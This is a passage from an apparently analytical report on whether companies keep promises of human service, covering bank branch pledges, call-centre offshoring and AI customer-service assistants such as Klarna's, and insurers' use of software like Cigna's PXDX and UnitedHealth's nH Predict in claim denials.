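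Australia's large banks have promised to keep branches outside the big cities until set dates. *CBA extends the life of regional bank branches* (NBN News, 2026) reported on 1 October that Commonwealth Bank would keep all its regional branches until 2030, extending an earlier promise. ANZ followed five weeks later. *Bank branch numbers fall by 97 as five-year losses top 1,200* (Martin, 2026) found that regional closures had slowed while the four biggest banks had moratoriums in place. Australia lost 97 branches in the year to June 2026, compared with an average of more than 240 a year over five years.

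Martin (2026) reports in *ANZ commits to regional branches until 2030 amid Suncorp integration* that ANZ has promised to keep at least one branch in every regional community where it or Suncorp Bank, which it bought in 2024, now has one. The promise lasts until at least December 2030. ANZ will keep at least two branches in communities of over 100,000 people and at least three in those of over 200,000. But it may first merge branches in up to 19 places where the two networks overlap, and its promise of no regional closures at all applies only after it has combined the networks. Independent agents provide some of Suncorp's services, and ANZ will not open a branch to replace an agency if the agent leaves.

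Merger conditions could explain part of ANZ's commitment. Australia's treasurer approved its Suncorp purchase on condition that regional branches stay open for three years, until mid-2027, and ANZ says it will not start merging branches before August 2027. But the condition does not explain why ANZ committed itself for more than three years after that. ANZ attributes the commitment to its growth strategy, and Commonwealth Bank's announcement a month earlier may have made it awkward to offer less.

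### Why American banks are opening branches again

The number of American bank branches has begun to rise, although banks have not generally promised to keep them. NCRC's *After 15 years of bank closures, new branches are having a resurgence* reports net gains of 71 in the last quarter of 2025 and 50 in the first quarter of 2026, which brought the total to 74,511 full-service branches. NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for fair access to banking, counts fewer kinds of branch than the FDIC does. In the second quarter, banks opened 261 branches and closed 248, a net gain of 13. Place (2026), in *Branch openings outpace closings for three straight quarters*, calls the growth over these three quarters the first sustained rise in 17 years.

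The three gains add up to 134 branches, or less than 0.2% of the network. Late filings could also change the figures and easily erase a gain of 13. The earlier decline was much faster. Dela Cruz and Shah (2024) reported that closures exceeded openings by 960 in the first quarter of 2022 and by 439 in the third quarter of 2024.

NCRC found that the change came almost entirely from fewer closures, while openings held steady. After years of cuts, banks may have run out of branches that were easy to close. ProSight's *Branch numbers stabilize as banks reaffirm the value of community presence* supports this explanation. It reports that banks closed 542 branches in the first nine months of 2025, the fewest since 2011, and quotes a consultant who describes the network as near equilibrium.

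Banks are also opening branches to compete for deposits. American Banker's *The more things change* reports that PNC is spending $2 billion to add 300 branches by 2030, and that JPMorgan Chase, which plans more than 500 new ones by 2027, added a net 116 in 2025. A new freestanding branch costs about $3.5 million and takes four years to break even, but a bank that can wait that long can treat it as an investment in cheap deposits.

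Banks open branches where the money is. NCRC's *Bank branch trends for 2026 (2nd quarter)* found growth in the Southeast, the Southwest and the Rocky Mountain states, and continued losses around New York and other large northern cities. In the latest year of tax data, Florida gained more than $20 billion in taxpayers' income from people moving between states. New branches in cities like Dallas don't help customers in the 209 American counties that have only one full-service branch left.

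The type of branch is changing too. Over five quarters, banks opened 19 branches in supermarkets and other shops and closed 96. *Citizens to exit in-store branches, build standalones nearby* (Kline, 2026) reports that Citizens will close most of its supermarket branches and replace about half of them with standalone ones. It hopes the new branches will attract $20 billion to $30 billion in deposits. People used the supermarket counters mainly for routine transactions, which they can now do by phone, but they still visit full branches for advice and private conversations.

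Some banks have reached the opposite conclusion. *D.C. area bank cuts ties with its branches for a digital future* (Reosti, 2026) reports that Forbright, a bank near Washington, collected more than $4 billion in online deposits in two years and is now selling all its branches. American banking therefore seems to be splitting into staffed and automated firms, as the product-feature hypothesis predicts. But the staffed banks could close a branch next year without breaking any promise.

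### Competition or falling use

The main pledges differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say which difference mattered.

| Pledge | Owner | What it protected | End date | Use of branches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Australia Bank, before 2007 | Shareholders | Last branches in town | None reported | Not known | Broken after three years, according to a union |
| RBS and NatWest, 2010 | Mostly the state | Banking services where it was the last bank | None | Down 30% in four years | Dropped in 2014 |
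| Nationwide, from 2019 | Its members | One branch per town, later every branch | 2021, now 2030 | Customers up 11% in the latest year | Kept and renewed, with shorter hours at 88 branches |
| RBS, 2026 | Shareholders | Remaining RBS branches | 2029 | Long decline | Too early to judge |
| ANZ, 2026 | Shareholders | A branch in every regional community it serves | December 2030 | Not known | Too early to judge |

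Nationwide's record fits the theory that a mutual will consider what its members lose when a branch closes. But Nationwide is a single case, and Commonwealth Bank, which is owned by shareholders, has also renewed its promise. State ownership did not stop RBS from breaking its pledge. The government had rescued the bank and hoped to sell it, so it also had reasons to want lower costs.

An end date affects how people judge a promise as well as how a bank behaves. If RBS had promised in 2010 to protect the last branches in town until the spring of 2014, it would have kept that promise nearly everywhere, with exceptions such as Farsley. RBS set no end date, so people remember a broken pledge. Nationwide has now kept its promise for seven years, longer than RBS did, but it has never reached an end date while wanting to close much of its network. Its renewals show that the promise has suited it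 so far.

A bank may also promise what it intended to do anyway. Which? had recorded only 21 closures by Nationwide in the four years before its 2019 pledge, compared with 638 by NatWest and 404 by RBS, so the pledge itself may have kept few branches open. The same may be true of RBS's 2026 promise, which came at the end of a closure programme.

The evidence that branch use fell is strong, but most of it comes from banks that were defending closures. RBS reported a 30% drop in transactions before it abandoned its pledge, so 70% remained, and Knott End kept nearly four-fifths of its traffic. These declines still made each visit more expensive for the bank, and a bank with another reason to cut costs would then look at its quietest branches first.

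There is little sign that cheaper digital rivals forced RBS to break its promise. Monzo and Revolut did not launch until 2015, the year after RBS gave up the pledge. Older rivals did more damage because their closures added to the number of towns RBS had promised to serve. The bank's owner and its losses also put pressure on costs, as did competitors. Falling branch use therefore looks like the main reason RBS broke its promise, with rivals' closures adding to the problem. Competition has had the opposite effect in growing American cities, where banks open branches to take deposits from one another.

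That conclusion rests on a few banks, and on evidence from press releases, campaigners and unions as well as Parliament and regulators. A bank that quietly lets a promise lapse may leave hardly any record, so the known cases could make pledges look stronger or weaker than they are. The promises by Nationwide, Commonwealth Bank and ANZ can all lapse around 2030. If one of these banks declines to renew, its rivals will have to decide whether to keep paying for their branches when that bank no longer has to, which would be a better test of unraveling than anything RBS did.

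## Call centres and customer support, from offshoring to AI

Cuts to a helpline are harder to see than the closure of a bank branch. A company can keep the same number and opening hours while it lengthens the menu, moves the call centre abroad or leaves callers on hold for half an hour. Companies have done all of these things since the 1990s, first with recorded menus, then by hiring agents in countries with lower wages, and most recently with generative AI.

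### Telephone menus and the search for a person

An interactive voice response system plays a list of options and routes the call by the key the caller presses or the word they speak. These systems spread during the 1990s, mainly because they were cheap. ABC News' *To Vent Customer Service Frustrations, Press '1'* puts typical costs in the mid-2000s at up to $1 a minute for an agent in the United States, about 40 cents for one in India, and less than 15 cents for a computer.

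At those rates, a six-minute call cost $6 with an agent at home, $2.40 with an agent in India or 90 cents with a computer. A company that moved the call to India made about 70% of the saving it could have made with a computer, and the caller still reached a person. So a promise of human service was much cheaper to keep if the agents didn't have to be at home.

In January 2005 Paul English, an American internet entrepreneur, began using his blog to post ways to get past companies' phone menus. *Customer service and human dignity* (Udell, 2016) reproduces some of the early entries. American Express customers had to press 0 repeatedly, while callers to one Bank of America number could say "operator" at any point. English told NPR (2005) that the list had received over a million hits in a few months. He hoped companies would be embarrassed by how much effort people put into avoiding their menus,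 and would simplify them.

The list grew into a campaign called GetHuman. Its website set out how companies should treat callers and invited visitors to rate the companies, according to United Press International's *Campaign to get human at customer service* (2006). The Sun Journal reported that, a year after English began, the site was attracting a million users a month.

English's tricks worked because the companies still employed people to answer calls but had made them hard to find. The companies had a reason to keep it that way, since the menus would have saved very little money if everyone had known to press 0.

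A decade later, callers were no better off. WGBH's *Hate customer service calls* (2016) described people spending hours trying to get a question answered, and GetHuman had added human "problem solvers" to deal with companies on callers' behalf. AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes an advertising-funded service that waits on hold and calls the customer back once a person answers. The most determined callers had found a way around the menus, which may have eased the pressure on companies to improve them.

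GetHuman's popularity shows how annoyed people were, but annoyance costs a company money only if customers leave. When most banks and phone companies have similar menus, an angry customer has no better company to switch to.

### Calls that went abroad and came back

Once some companies had offshored their calls to India or the Philippines and others had not, customers could compare companies by where they answered calls. Several companies then tried to win customers by bringing calls back or by advertising that they had never moved them.

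Dell, the computer maker, was early to reverse some of its offshoring. In November 2003, after corporate customers complained, it stopped sending their support calls for two product lines to Bangalore. Calls from home users still went to India. In late 2008 Dell began selling home users a plan called Your Tech Team, which cost $12.95 a month and guaranteed an agent in North America, with an average wait of two minutes or less. At the rates ABC News reported, an American agent cost 60 cents a minute more than an Indian one, so the fee covered the extra cost of about 22 minutes of calls a month. Few people need that much help with a computer, though those who do were probably the most eager to subscribe.

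Delta Air Lines stopped using call centres in India in April 2009, saying that customers did not like them, but kept its call centres in Jamaica and South Africa. In July 2011 Santander's British bank went further, moving its retail call centres back from India and creating 500 jobs in Glasgow, Leicester and Liverpool, because customers had said they preferred to speak to someone in Britain. Santander's customers now do nearly all their banking digitally, so a promise to answer calls in Britain should cost less to keep than it did in 2011.

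BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, promised in 2016 to answer most of its consumer calls in Britain by a set date. From January 2020 it answered all of them in Britain or Ireland, almost a year ahead of its plan. Vodafone, a rival, announced 2,100 new customer service jobs in Britain in March 2017, five months after Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, fined it £4.6 million, partly for mishandling complaints.

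Discover, an American credit card company, built its advertising around the promise that customers could reach staff in the United States at any hour. Capital One bought Discover in May 2025, so a company that had not made the promise now decides whether to keep it. Klein and Leffler's theory suggests that Capital One will keep it only if the extra customers are worth more than the savings from cheaper staff.

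| Company | Promise or change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Dell | 2003: some corporate calls return from India | 2008: home users can pay for a North American agent |
| Delta | 2009: no more calls to India | Centres in Jamaica and South Africa stayed open |
| Santander UK | 2011: retail calls return to Britain | Customers moved most transactions online |
| BT | 2016: most consumer calls in Britain | 2020: all calls in Britain or Ireland |
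| Discover | Advertised agents based in the United States | 2025: Capital One bought the company |

None of these companies brought calls home because it had become the cheaper option. The record counts against simple unraveling, because a large and lasting cost gap did not drive every firm to the cheapest supplier, and some firms that had moved calls abroad brought them back. It fits the product-feature hypothesis better, especially in Dell's case, where some customers paid a separate fee for a service that others went without.

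These promises covered where agents worked but not how many there would be. BT announced in 2023 that it would cut up to 55,000 jobs by 2030, about 10,000 of them through automation and AI. Philip Jansen, its chief executive at the time, said customers would not feel they were dealing with robots. BT could make all those cuts and still answer every call in Britain or Ireland, but callers might wait much longer.

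### How a small cut makes a long queue

Waiting times rise slowly as a call centre gets busier, then very fast. A formula based on the work of the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century, gives the average wait as

W = P × T / (c − a)

Here c is the number of agents and T is the average length of a call. The workload, a, is the number of agents who would be busy at any moment if nobody had to wait. P is the probability that a caller has to wait, which depends on a and c. The formula assumes that calls arrive at random and that nobody hangs up.

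Suppose a centre receives 100 calls an hour and each takes six minutes. That is ten hours of work every hour, so a is 10. The table shows how the wait changes when the company cuts staff, with and without help from AI.

| Situation | Agents | Calls an hour | Minutes per call | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original centre | 14 | 100 | 6 | 16 seconds |
| Three agents leave | 11 | 100 | 6 | 4 minutes |
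| AI takes half the calls and half the agents leave | 7 | 50 | 6 | 58 seconds |
| The same, but AI takes the easy calls | 7 | 50 | 8 | 21 minutes |

In the last row, which is the most relevant to AI, the company has halved its staff because AI has halved the calls. But the remaining calls take eight minutes on average instead of six, and the wait rises from about 16 seconds to 21 minutes. The centre would need 11 agents to bring the wait back below 16 seconds, so an AI that handles half the calls has replaced only three of the 14 people.

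Few real queues would get as bad as this one, because callers hang up. Still, a manager who counts the calls that AI answers, but not the length of those it passes on, can easily lay off too many staff. The company would still be offering human help to everyone, but its compliance would be nominal, possibly by mistake.

### Klarna before the reversal

Klarna relied on outside contractors for customer service before it introduced its AI assistant. HR Dive, a trade news site, reported that 500 Klarna workers, some of them in customer service, moved to the outsourcing company Foundever in September 2023. In early 2024 Klarna's CEO, Siemiatkowski, told CBS News (*Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*) that the company needed about 3,000 agents on average and employed none of them itself.

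Klarna (2024) announced on 27 February that its assistant, built with OpenAI's technology, had been live for a month. It said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, made 25% fewer repeat enquiries, and were as satisfied as they were with human agents, according to the company. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its contractors and what it now expected to pay them.

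Klarna's claim about 700 agents was more modest than many headlines suggested. Its assistant handled two-thirds of the chats but reduced the need for agents by less than a quarter. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents would have had just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Agents can handle several chats at once, but many of these conversations were probably short and simple. Klarna also needed agents to answer phone calls.

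In its announcement, Klarna was already offering customers the choice of a live agent, Euronews (2024) reported the next day. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that he thought this choice was important, but he emphasised replacing human workers with AI. By December, Fortune (2024) reported, he had presented Klarna's results with an AI-generated version of himself to prove that AI could ultimately do every job.

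### "Always a human"

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organised customer service, and that this had lowered quality. He now thought it critical to tell customers that "there will be always a human if you want". A Klarna spokesperson told CX Dive, which reported the interview, that the company was investing in human service.

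In 2024 Klarna said customers could "still" choose to deal with a human, and in 2025 its chief executive made something closer to a pledge, with no end date. The reversal was partly a change of emphasis, because Klarna's AI assistant continued to handle two-thirds of enquiries.

The spokesperson also said that, since the assistant's launch, response times had improved by 82% and repeat problems had fallen by 25%. Both figures match those Klarna published after the first month (a drop from 11 minutes to two is 82%), so they could not show whether service had since become worse. Nor did they show how long a customer waited for a person.

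Klarna planned to staff the human option through what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type" of arrangement, starting with a pilot. It would recruit students, professionals and entrepreneurs to work remotely and flexibly. One aim was to replace the thousands of agents Klarna used through contractors, so the recruits would not necessarily increase the number of people available.

Flexible staffing makes an open-ended pledge cheaper to keep, because Klarna need not pay many agents to sit idle when few customers want a person. It also makes the pledge cheaper to abandon, because Klarna has no long contract to break or trained department to close. Customers might also wait longer when few agents choose to work, unless Klarna raises the pay at those times.

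Six months later, Klarna was again promoting its savings. CX Dive (2025) reported in November that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and, according to Siemiatkowski, had saved $60 million. Active customers had risen by 32% in a year, while the assistant's workload was 22% above the original 700 agents, so it was not obviously taking over a larger share of the work. Siemiatkowski also predicted on the earnings call that customer service would matter more as competition increased, because customers would choose companies they trusted (Klarna, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

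### What Klarna's accounts show

Klarna's spending gives some idea of whether it acted on the promise. Klarna (2026) reported that customer service and operations cost it $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $51 million a year earlier. The table also includes the figures CX Dive reported for the third quarter, and shows each figure as a share of Klarna's revenue and per active consumer.

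| Quarter | Customer service and operations | Share of revenue | Cost per active consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | $42 million | 5.9% | 49 cents |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $51 million | 6.2% | 46 cents |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $50 million | 5.5% | 44 cents |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $58 million | 5.6% | 48 cents |

Klarna's total spending rose by 38% in under two years as it gained tens of millions of consumers. Its spending per consumer stayed between 44 and 49 cents a quarter, so the increase in the total does not by itself show a large investment in people. The small rise in spending per consumer since the third quarter of 2025 could reflect a decision to provide more human help, but it could also reflect higher wages, changes in exchange rates or spending on operations unrelated to support.

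Klarna's workforce figures are even less useful here. Klarna reported that its headcount fell by 49% between late 2022 and late 2025, and credited AI with making its remaining staff more productive. But that headcount never included its contractors' agents, and part of the fall came from moving 500 employees to Foundever rather than from AI.

The wording of the promise has become narrower in at least one place. Siemiatkowski had promised a person to anyone who wanted one. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which the board signed in February 2026, says customers can ask for a human agent or a callback if the assistant "cannot resolve an issue". The difference may be just loose drafting, but if Klarna let the assistant decide when it had failed, customers who simply prefer a person would have no right to one under Klarna's own policy.

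Klarna aims to resolve most complaints within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours. But a complaint is more formal than an ordinary question, and the company has set no time-bound targets for its effects on consumers. Klarna would still have provided a human if it called a customer back after three days. Its annual report also mentions contracts with customer service agencies, so the flexible workforce had evidently not replaced all the contractors by early 2026.

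In late 2026 Klarna still has good reason to watch its costs. Klarna (2026) reported in November that third-quarter revenue had grown 12% to just over $1 billion, but that it had made a net loss of $65 million. On the same day, it gave a small group of users an AI assistant for shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*. Returns were among the tasks its first assistant took over from people in 2024.

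When Siemiatkowski called human contact a "VIP experience", he raised the possibility that Klarna would charge for it. By mid-2026 the company had two million paying subscribers, but it promoted its new plans with cashback and other benefits, not access to a person. Klarna seems not to have dropped its promise of human contact or started charging for it, but outsiders cannot tell how well it is keeping that promise.

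### Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, reversed much faster than Klarna. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, software that talks to callers. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

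The bank cancelled the cuts in August and apologised. It admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant when it decided that it did not need the 45 jobs. Even a drop of 2,000 calls a week, the bank's own figure, would not have justified cutting that many. An agent who takes 40 calls a day answers 200 a week, so the drop would free about ten people. If calls were increasing, the bank could not spare anyone.

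Commonwealth Bank had made no promise to customers about those jobs. Customers knew only that they were waiting, but employees could see that the cuts were creating the queue, and they could take their evidence to a union and a tribunal.

Salesforce, an American business software company, has not reversed its cuts to support staff. Marc Benioff, its chief executive, said on a podcast in 2025 that it had reduced these staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling about half of its conversations with customers. The company moved some of the affected employees to other jobs. Benioff reported that customers were about as satisfied with the AI as with people. But Salesforce sells the same kind of AI to other companies, so its own support department also helps it advertise the product.

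Salesforce's staff cut appears to be nearly in proportion to the AI's share of conversations, which is risky if the conversations left to people are harder. Salesforce may have had more staff than it needed, or its AI may help the remaining agents work faster. Its customers are businesses, many of which pay extra for support plans that include help by phone at any hour. A company that depends on Salesforce to run its sales department can therefore pay for a shorter wait, as Dell's customers could in 2008.

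A company can also save money by changing how its staff talk to customers. Frontier Airlines closed its telephone line in November 2022 and offered online chat instead, with human agents available. An agent can handle several chats at once but only one call. Customers could still reach a person unless they could not easily type on a phone in an airport.

### Did customers bring the people back?

The reported complaints about Klarna's assistant concerned poor answers, so the company's retreat does not prove that customers will reject service without people, though it is often treated as proof. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester told CX Dive that Klarna's customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle more complicated questions. She called the company almost "the poster child for bad AI deployment". A better assistant might have satisfied the same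 customers.

Klarna's denial that satisfaction had fallen at all and its chief executive's admission about quality could both be true, though they are hard to reconcile. On a five-point scale, the average stays the same if nine customers in ten rate the service 0.1 higher because it is faster, and the tenth, who may have a stolen card or a disputed debt, rates it 0.9 lower because the assistant cannot help.

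There is little sign that customers punished Klarna by leaving. Its active consumers increased by 32% in the year to September 2025, which included both its heavy reliance on AI and the reversal. Many customers could still have left, but growth that fast makes a mass exodus unlikely. Klarna also earns most of its income from shops, and a shopper who sees its name at the checkout may use it again despite an unhelpful chat months before. This weakens the threat of losing customers, which is supposed to make companies keep their promises without outside enforcement.

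Leggett suggested that Klarna's sale of shares to the public in September 2025 was another influence. Large savings from AI could have impressed investors beforehand. The promise of a human may also have helped the company's image, since Klarna made it four months before the sale, when it was being criticised for replacing people. Klarna could have had either motive even if no customers had left.

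The two main explanations imply different outcomes as AI improves. If companies brought people back only because the technology was not good enough, they should cut human service again once the technology is good enough, and lose few customers. If customers value being able to reach a person for its own sake, companies should keep the option even when hardly anyone uses it. AI is far more capable now than it was in early 2024, and Klarna's spending per consumer has not fallen since its reversal. That slightly favours the second explanation, but one company's spending is weak evidence, particularly when nobody outside Klarna knows how much of it goes to human staff.

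Companies hold much better evidence in their own records. Klarna could look only at customers whose problem the assistant solved, and compare how many stopped using Klarna when the screen showed a button for a human agent and when it did not. If the button made no difference, the complaints were about quality. Klarna could also remove the button for randomly chosen customers and follow those who never contacted support, to learn whether people value human help as a form of insurance. Most of the job applicants chose an AI interviewer over a person, which suggests that quality may explain many of the complaints, although applicants are not trying to recover lost money.

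The offshoring cases are harder to explain by technology alone. An agent in Bangalore could understand an unusual problem and make an exception if the company allowed it, but Santander and Delta both reported that customers disliked having their calls answered abroad. Some of that dislike may have come from poor phone lines, weak training or prejudice about accents. Companies accepted a higher cost per call for years because they believed customers cared who answered.

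News coverage also distorts the record. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank made headlines when they announced that AI was replacing people, and again when they changed course. A company that never publicised its use of AI can rehire staff without press coverage, and companies seldom announce that their customers now wait twenty minutes instead of two. Gartner's survey figures on layoffs cover far more companies than the few in the news. Gartner also predicted in March 2025 that half of the organisations expecting to cut their service staff substantially would abandon those plans by 2027. If that proves right, reversals will be common, but many will involve companies that never dismissed anyone.

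Waiting times would be more informative than announcements or staff numbers, but in most industries only the companies have them. British telecoms is an exception, because Ofcom publishes average waiting times for the main providers each year. Customers of BT and Vodafone can therefore check how quickly calls are answered now that staff have come back.

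## Promises that a person will make the decision

Customers can call a company to check whether it still answers its phone, but they have no similar way to check whether it keeps a promise that a person will make a decision. In early 2022, the insurer Cigna sent Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, a letter refusing to pay for a $350 blood test. A Cigna medical director, one of the doctors the company employs to review claims, had signed it. Van Terheyden suspected that nobody had looked closely at his case. ProPublica later saw internal records showing that the same medical director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

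American health insurers have promised, publicly and in their contracts, that clinicians will judge claims. The industry is a good place to study this kind of pledge because reporters and courts have obtained some of the records that patients never see.

### The insurers' pledge

In June 2025 dozens of insurers signed a six-part pledge on prior authorisation, which requires patients or their doctors to get an insurer's approval before treatment. According to CMS (2025), the federal agency that runs Medicare, one part was to "ensure medical professionals review all clinical denials".

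This part required nothing new. The insurers' trade association, AHIP (2025), called such review "a standard already in place" and said the commitment took effect immediately. It also said that progress "will be tracked and reported".

A year later, KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026) found that AHIP was reporting 6.5 million fewer prior authorisations, an 11% drop. That figure relates to a different part of the pledge and does not measure who reviewed the denials. The head of CMS had spoken of public dashboards, but none existed. Eight of the original insurers had not signed an April 2026 update on technology, though one later said it would.

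Patients cannot check for themselves who makes the decisions because, according to the National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments*, no standard requires insurers to disclose it. The pledge also does not require the "medical professionals" to be doctors or set a minimum for what counts as a review. It covers requests made before treatment, so it might not have helped van Terheyden, who had already had his blood test.

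### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system known as PXDX. Software compared each claim with a list of tests and the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for them. If the test and diagnosis did not match the list, the claim went to a medical director, who could reject it without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor described rejecting 50 claims in 10 seconds.

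Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for those two months.

But these doctors may never have read every file. Cigna had been paying many small claims without any review, because a proper review cost more than the claim. In 2014 it considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PXDX list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, ordinary denials would have cost almost $3.6 million, so refusing these claims would have saved money only if the doctors hardly looked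 at them.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it had designed PXDX to speed up payment. Patients have since sued. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial, and could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

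That last point is somewhat persuasive. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor can check for those diagnoses in seconds. Reading the file matters most when a patient is an exception, as van Terheyden seems to have been. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided it had been justified, and Cigna paid. Few patients reach an outside review, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

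No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors did enough. In March 2025 the judge dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let other claims proceed, in an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed March 2027 as the deadline for finishing their written arguments on whether the case can cover all affected patients.

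### UnitedHealth's prediction tool

The case against UnitedHealth concerns older people who need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses software called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient will stay, based on what happened to similar patients. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

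UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A federal judge dismissed most of the claims against the company because Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue because they depend on whether the company did what those documents said. The case therefore directly tests a promise that people will decide, and that promise has legal force because it is in a contract.

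UnitedHealth Group replied in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only physicians deny coverage, and that they judge each case individually without relying on nH Predict. NaviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar staff) and about 122 medical directors. Coordinators can approve care but must refer a possible denial to a medical director, and they use nH Predict to plan for patients' discharge and to help choose when to review whether a stay should continue.

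Software could therefore affect the outcome even if no doctor ever saw its prediction. If a coordinator schedules a review for day 18 because the software predicts a short stay, the doctor may have to decide a case that would otherwise have come up a week later. UnitedHealth Group says coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement. But Potter cites internal documents showing a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, which leaves little room for judgement.

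The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase doesn't prove that software made the decisions, because naviHealth's staff could have been stricter than the people who did the work before.

Potter explains that the "90% error rate" headlines often give for nH Predict comes from the complaint and refers only to denials that patients appealed, nearly all of which were overturned. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The headline figure is therefore misleading, because the error rate among the denials that nobody appealed could be high or low.

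The March 2026 order gives the patients' lawyers access to much better evidence. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, what savings it expected, and how it evaluated and paid the coordinators and medical directors. It does not have to disclose the source code. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients and set December 2027 as the earliest likely time for a trial.

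### How approval becomes routine

A company can turn careful review into a formality without telling its reviewers to be less careful. Suppose a reviewer needs 10 minutes to read a file and decide, and so can handle 48 cases in an eight-hour day. The company then introduces software that recommends a decision, which the reviewer can accept in one minute without reading the file. Because the work seems faster, managers assign more cases. Reading a file in full still takes an extra 10 minutes, and rejecting the recommendation takes 20 more, because the reviewer must write down reasons and perhaps phone the patient's doctor.

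| Cases a day | Minutes left after accepting every case | Files the reviewer can read in full | Most recommendations the reviewer can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 380 | 38 | 12 |
| 200 | 280 | 28 | 9 |
| 400 | 80 | 8 | 2 |

A reviewer with 400 cases a day can reject at most one recommendation in 200, however often the software is wrong, and can reach that rate only by knowing which files to open. Most of the files they open will support the recommendation, so skipping the next one seems reasonable. If the company also ranks reviewers by speed, the most careful ones look like the worst. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared.

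A rival that assigns 400 cases per reviewer needs a quarter as many reviewers as one that assigns 100. The cost gap resembles the one for helplines, except that customers have no queue to complain about. The heavier caseload is the purest form of nominal compliance, because a person still approves every decision.

### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

Companies rarely publish how often their staff overrule software, so the best evidence comes from experiments and appeals. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people checked facts with help from AI. Participants made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. Yet they gave its predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The same reviewer may therefore approve the AI's confident mistakes and overrule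 its good advice.

The most accurate arrangement in that experiment let the AI decide alone when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases, along with its prediction. An insurer that copied this arrangement could no longer promise that a person decides every case. Its customers might still be better off if the reviewers had enough time for the cases they kept. But wrongly refusing a treatment does more harm than getting a fact-check wrong, and software may be especially prone to confident mistakes about unusual patients.

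A similar problem has appeared in hiring. In 2022, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reported an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications, some with recommendations from higher- or lower-quality AI. They judged applicants' mathematical ability, and the right answers were known because the applicants' data came from an international test of adult skills. According to a summary by the writer Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with low-quality AI learned to work with it better over time, and that this improvement came from the more experienced recruiters.

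An employer that promises "a recruiter reads every application" could therefore make the promise less valuable by buying better software. Today's AI is much more capable than the tools of 2022, so recruiters may trust it more and read applications less carefully. But their inattention may also harm applicants less, because there are fewer mistakes to miss.

Appeals give a rough idea of the mistakes that get past reviewers. In 2023 private Medicare insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation, according to figures that Potter cites. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, so insurers reversed roughly 300,000 decisions, or about one denial in ten. The true share of wrong denials could be higher than one in ten, because many people with good cases never appeal. It could also be far below the 80% success rate on appeal,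 because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some send in new medical evidence.

### Why attention becomes more expensive

A simple version of Bastani and Cachon's 2025 model shows why attentive review costs more as AI becomes more reliable, a problem they called the human-AI contracting paradox.

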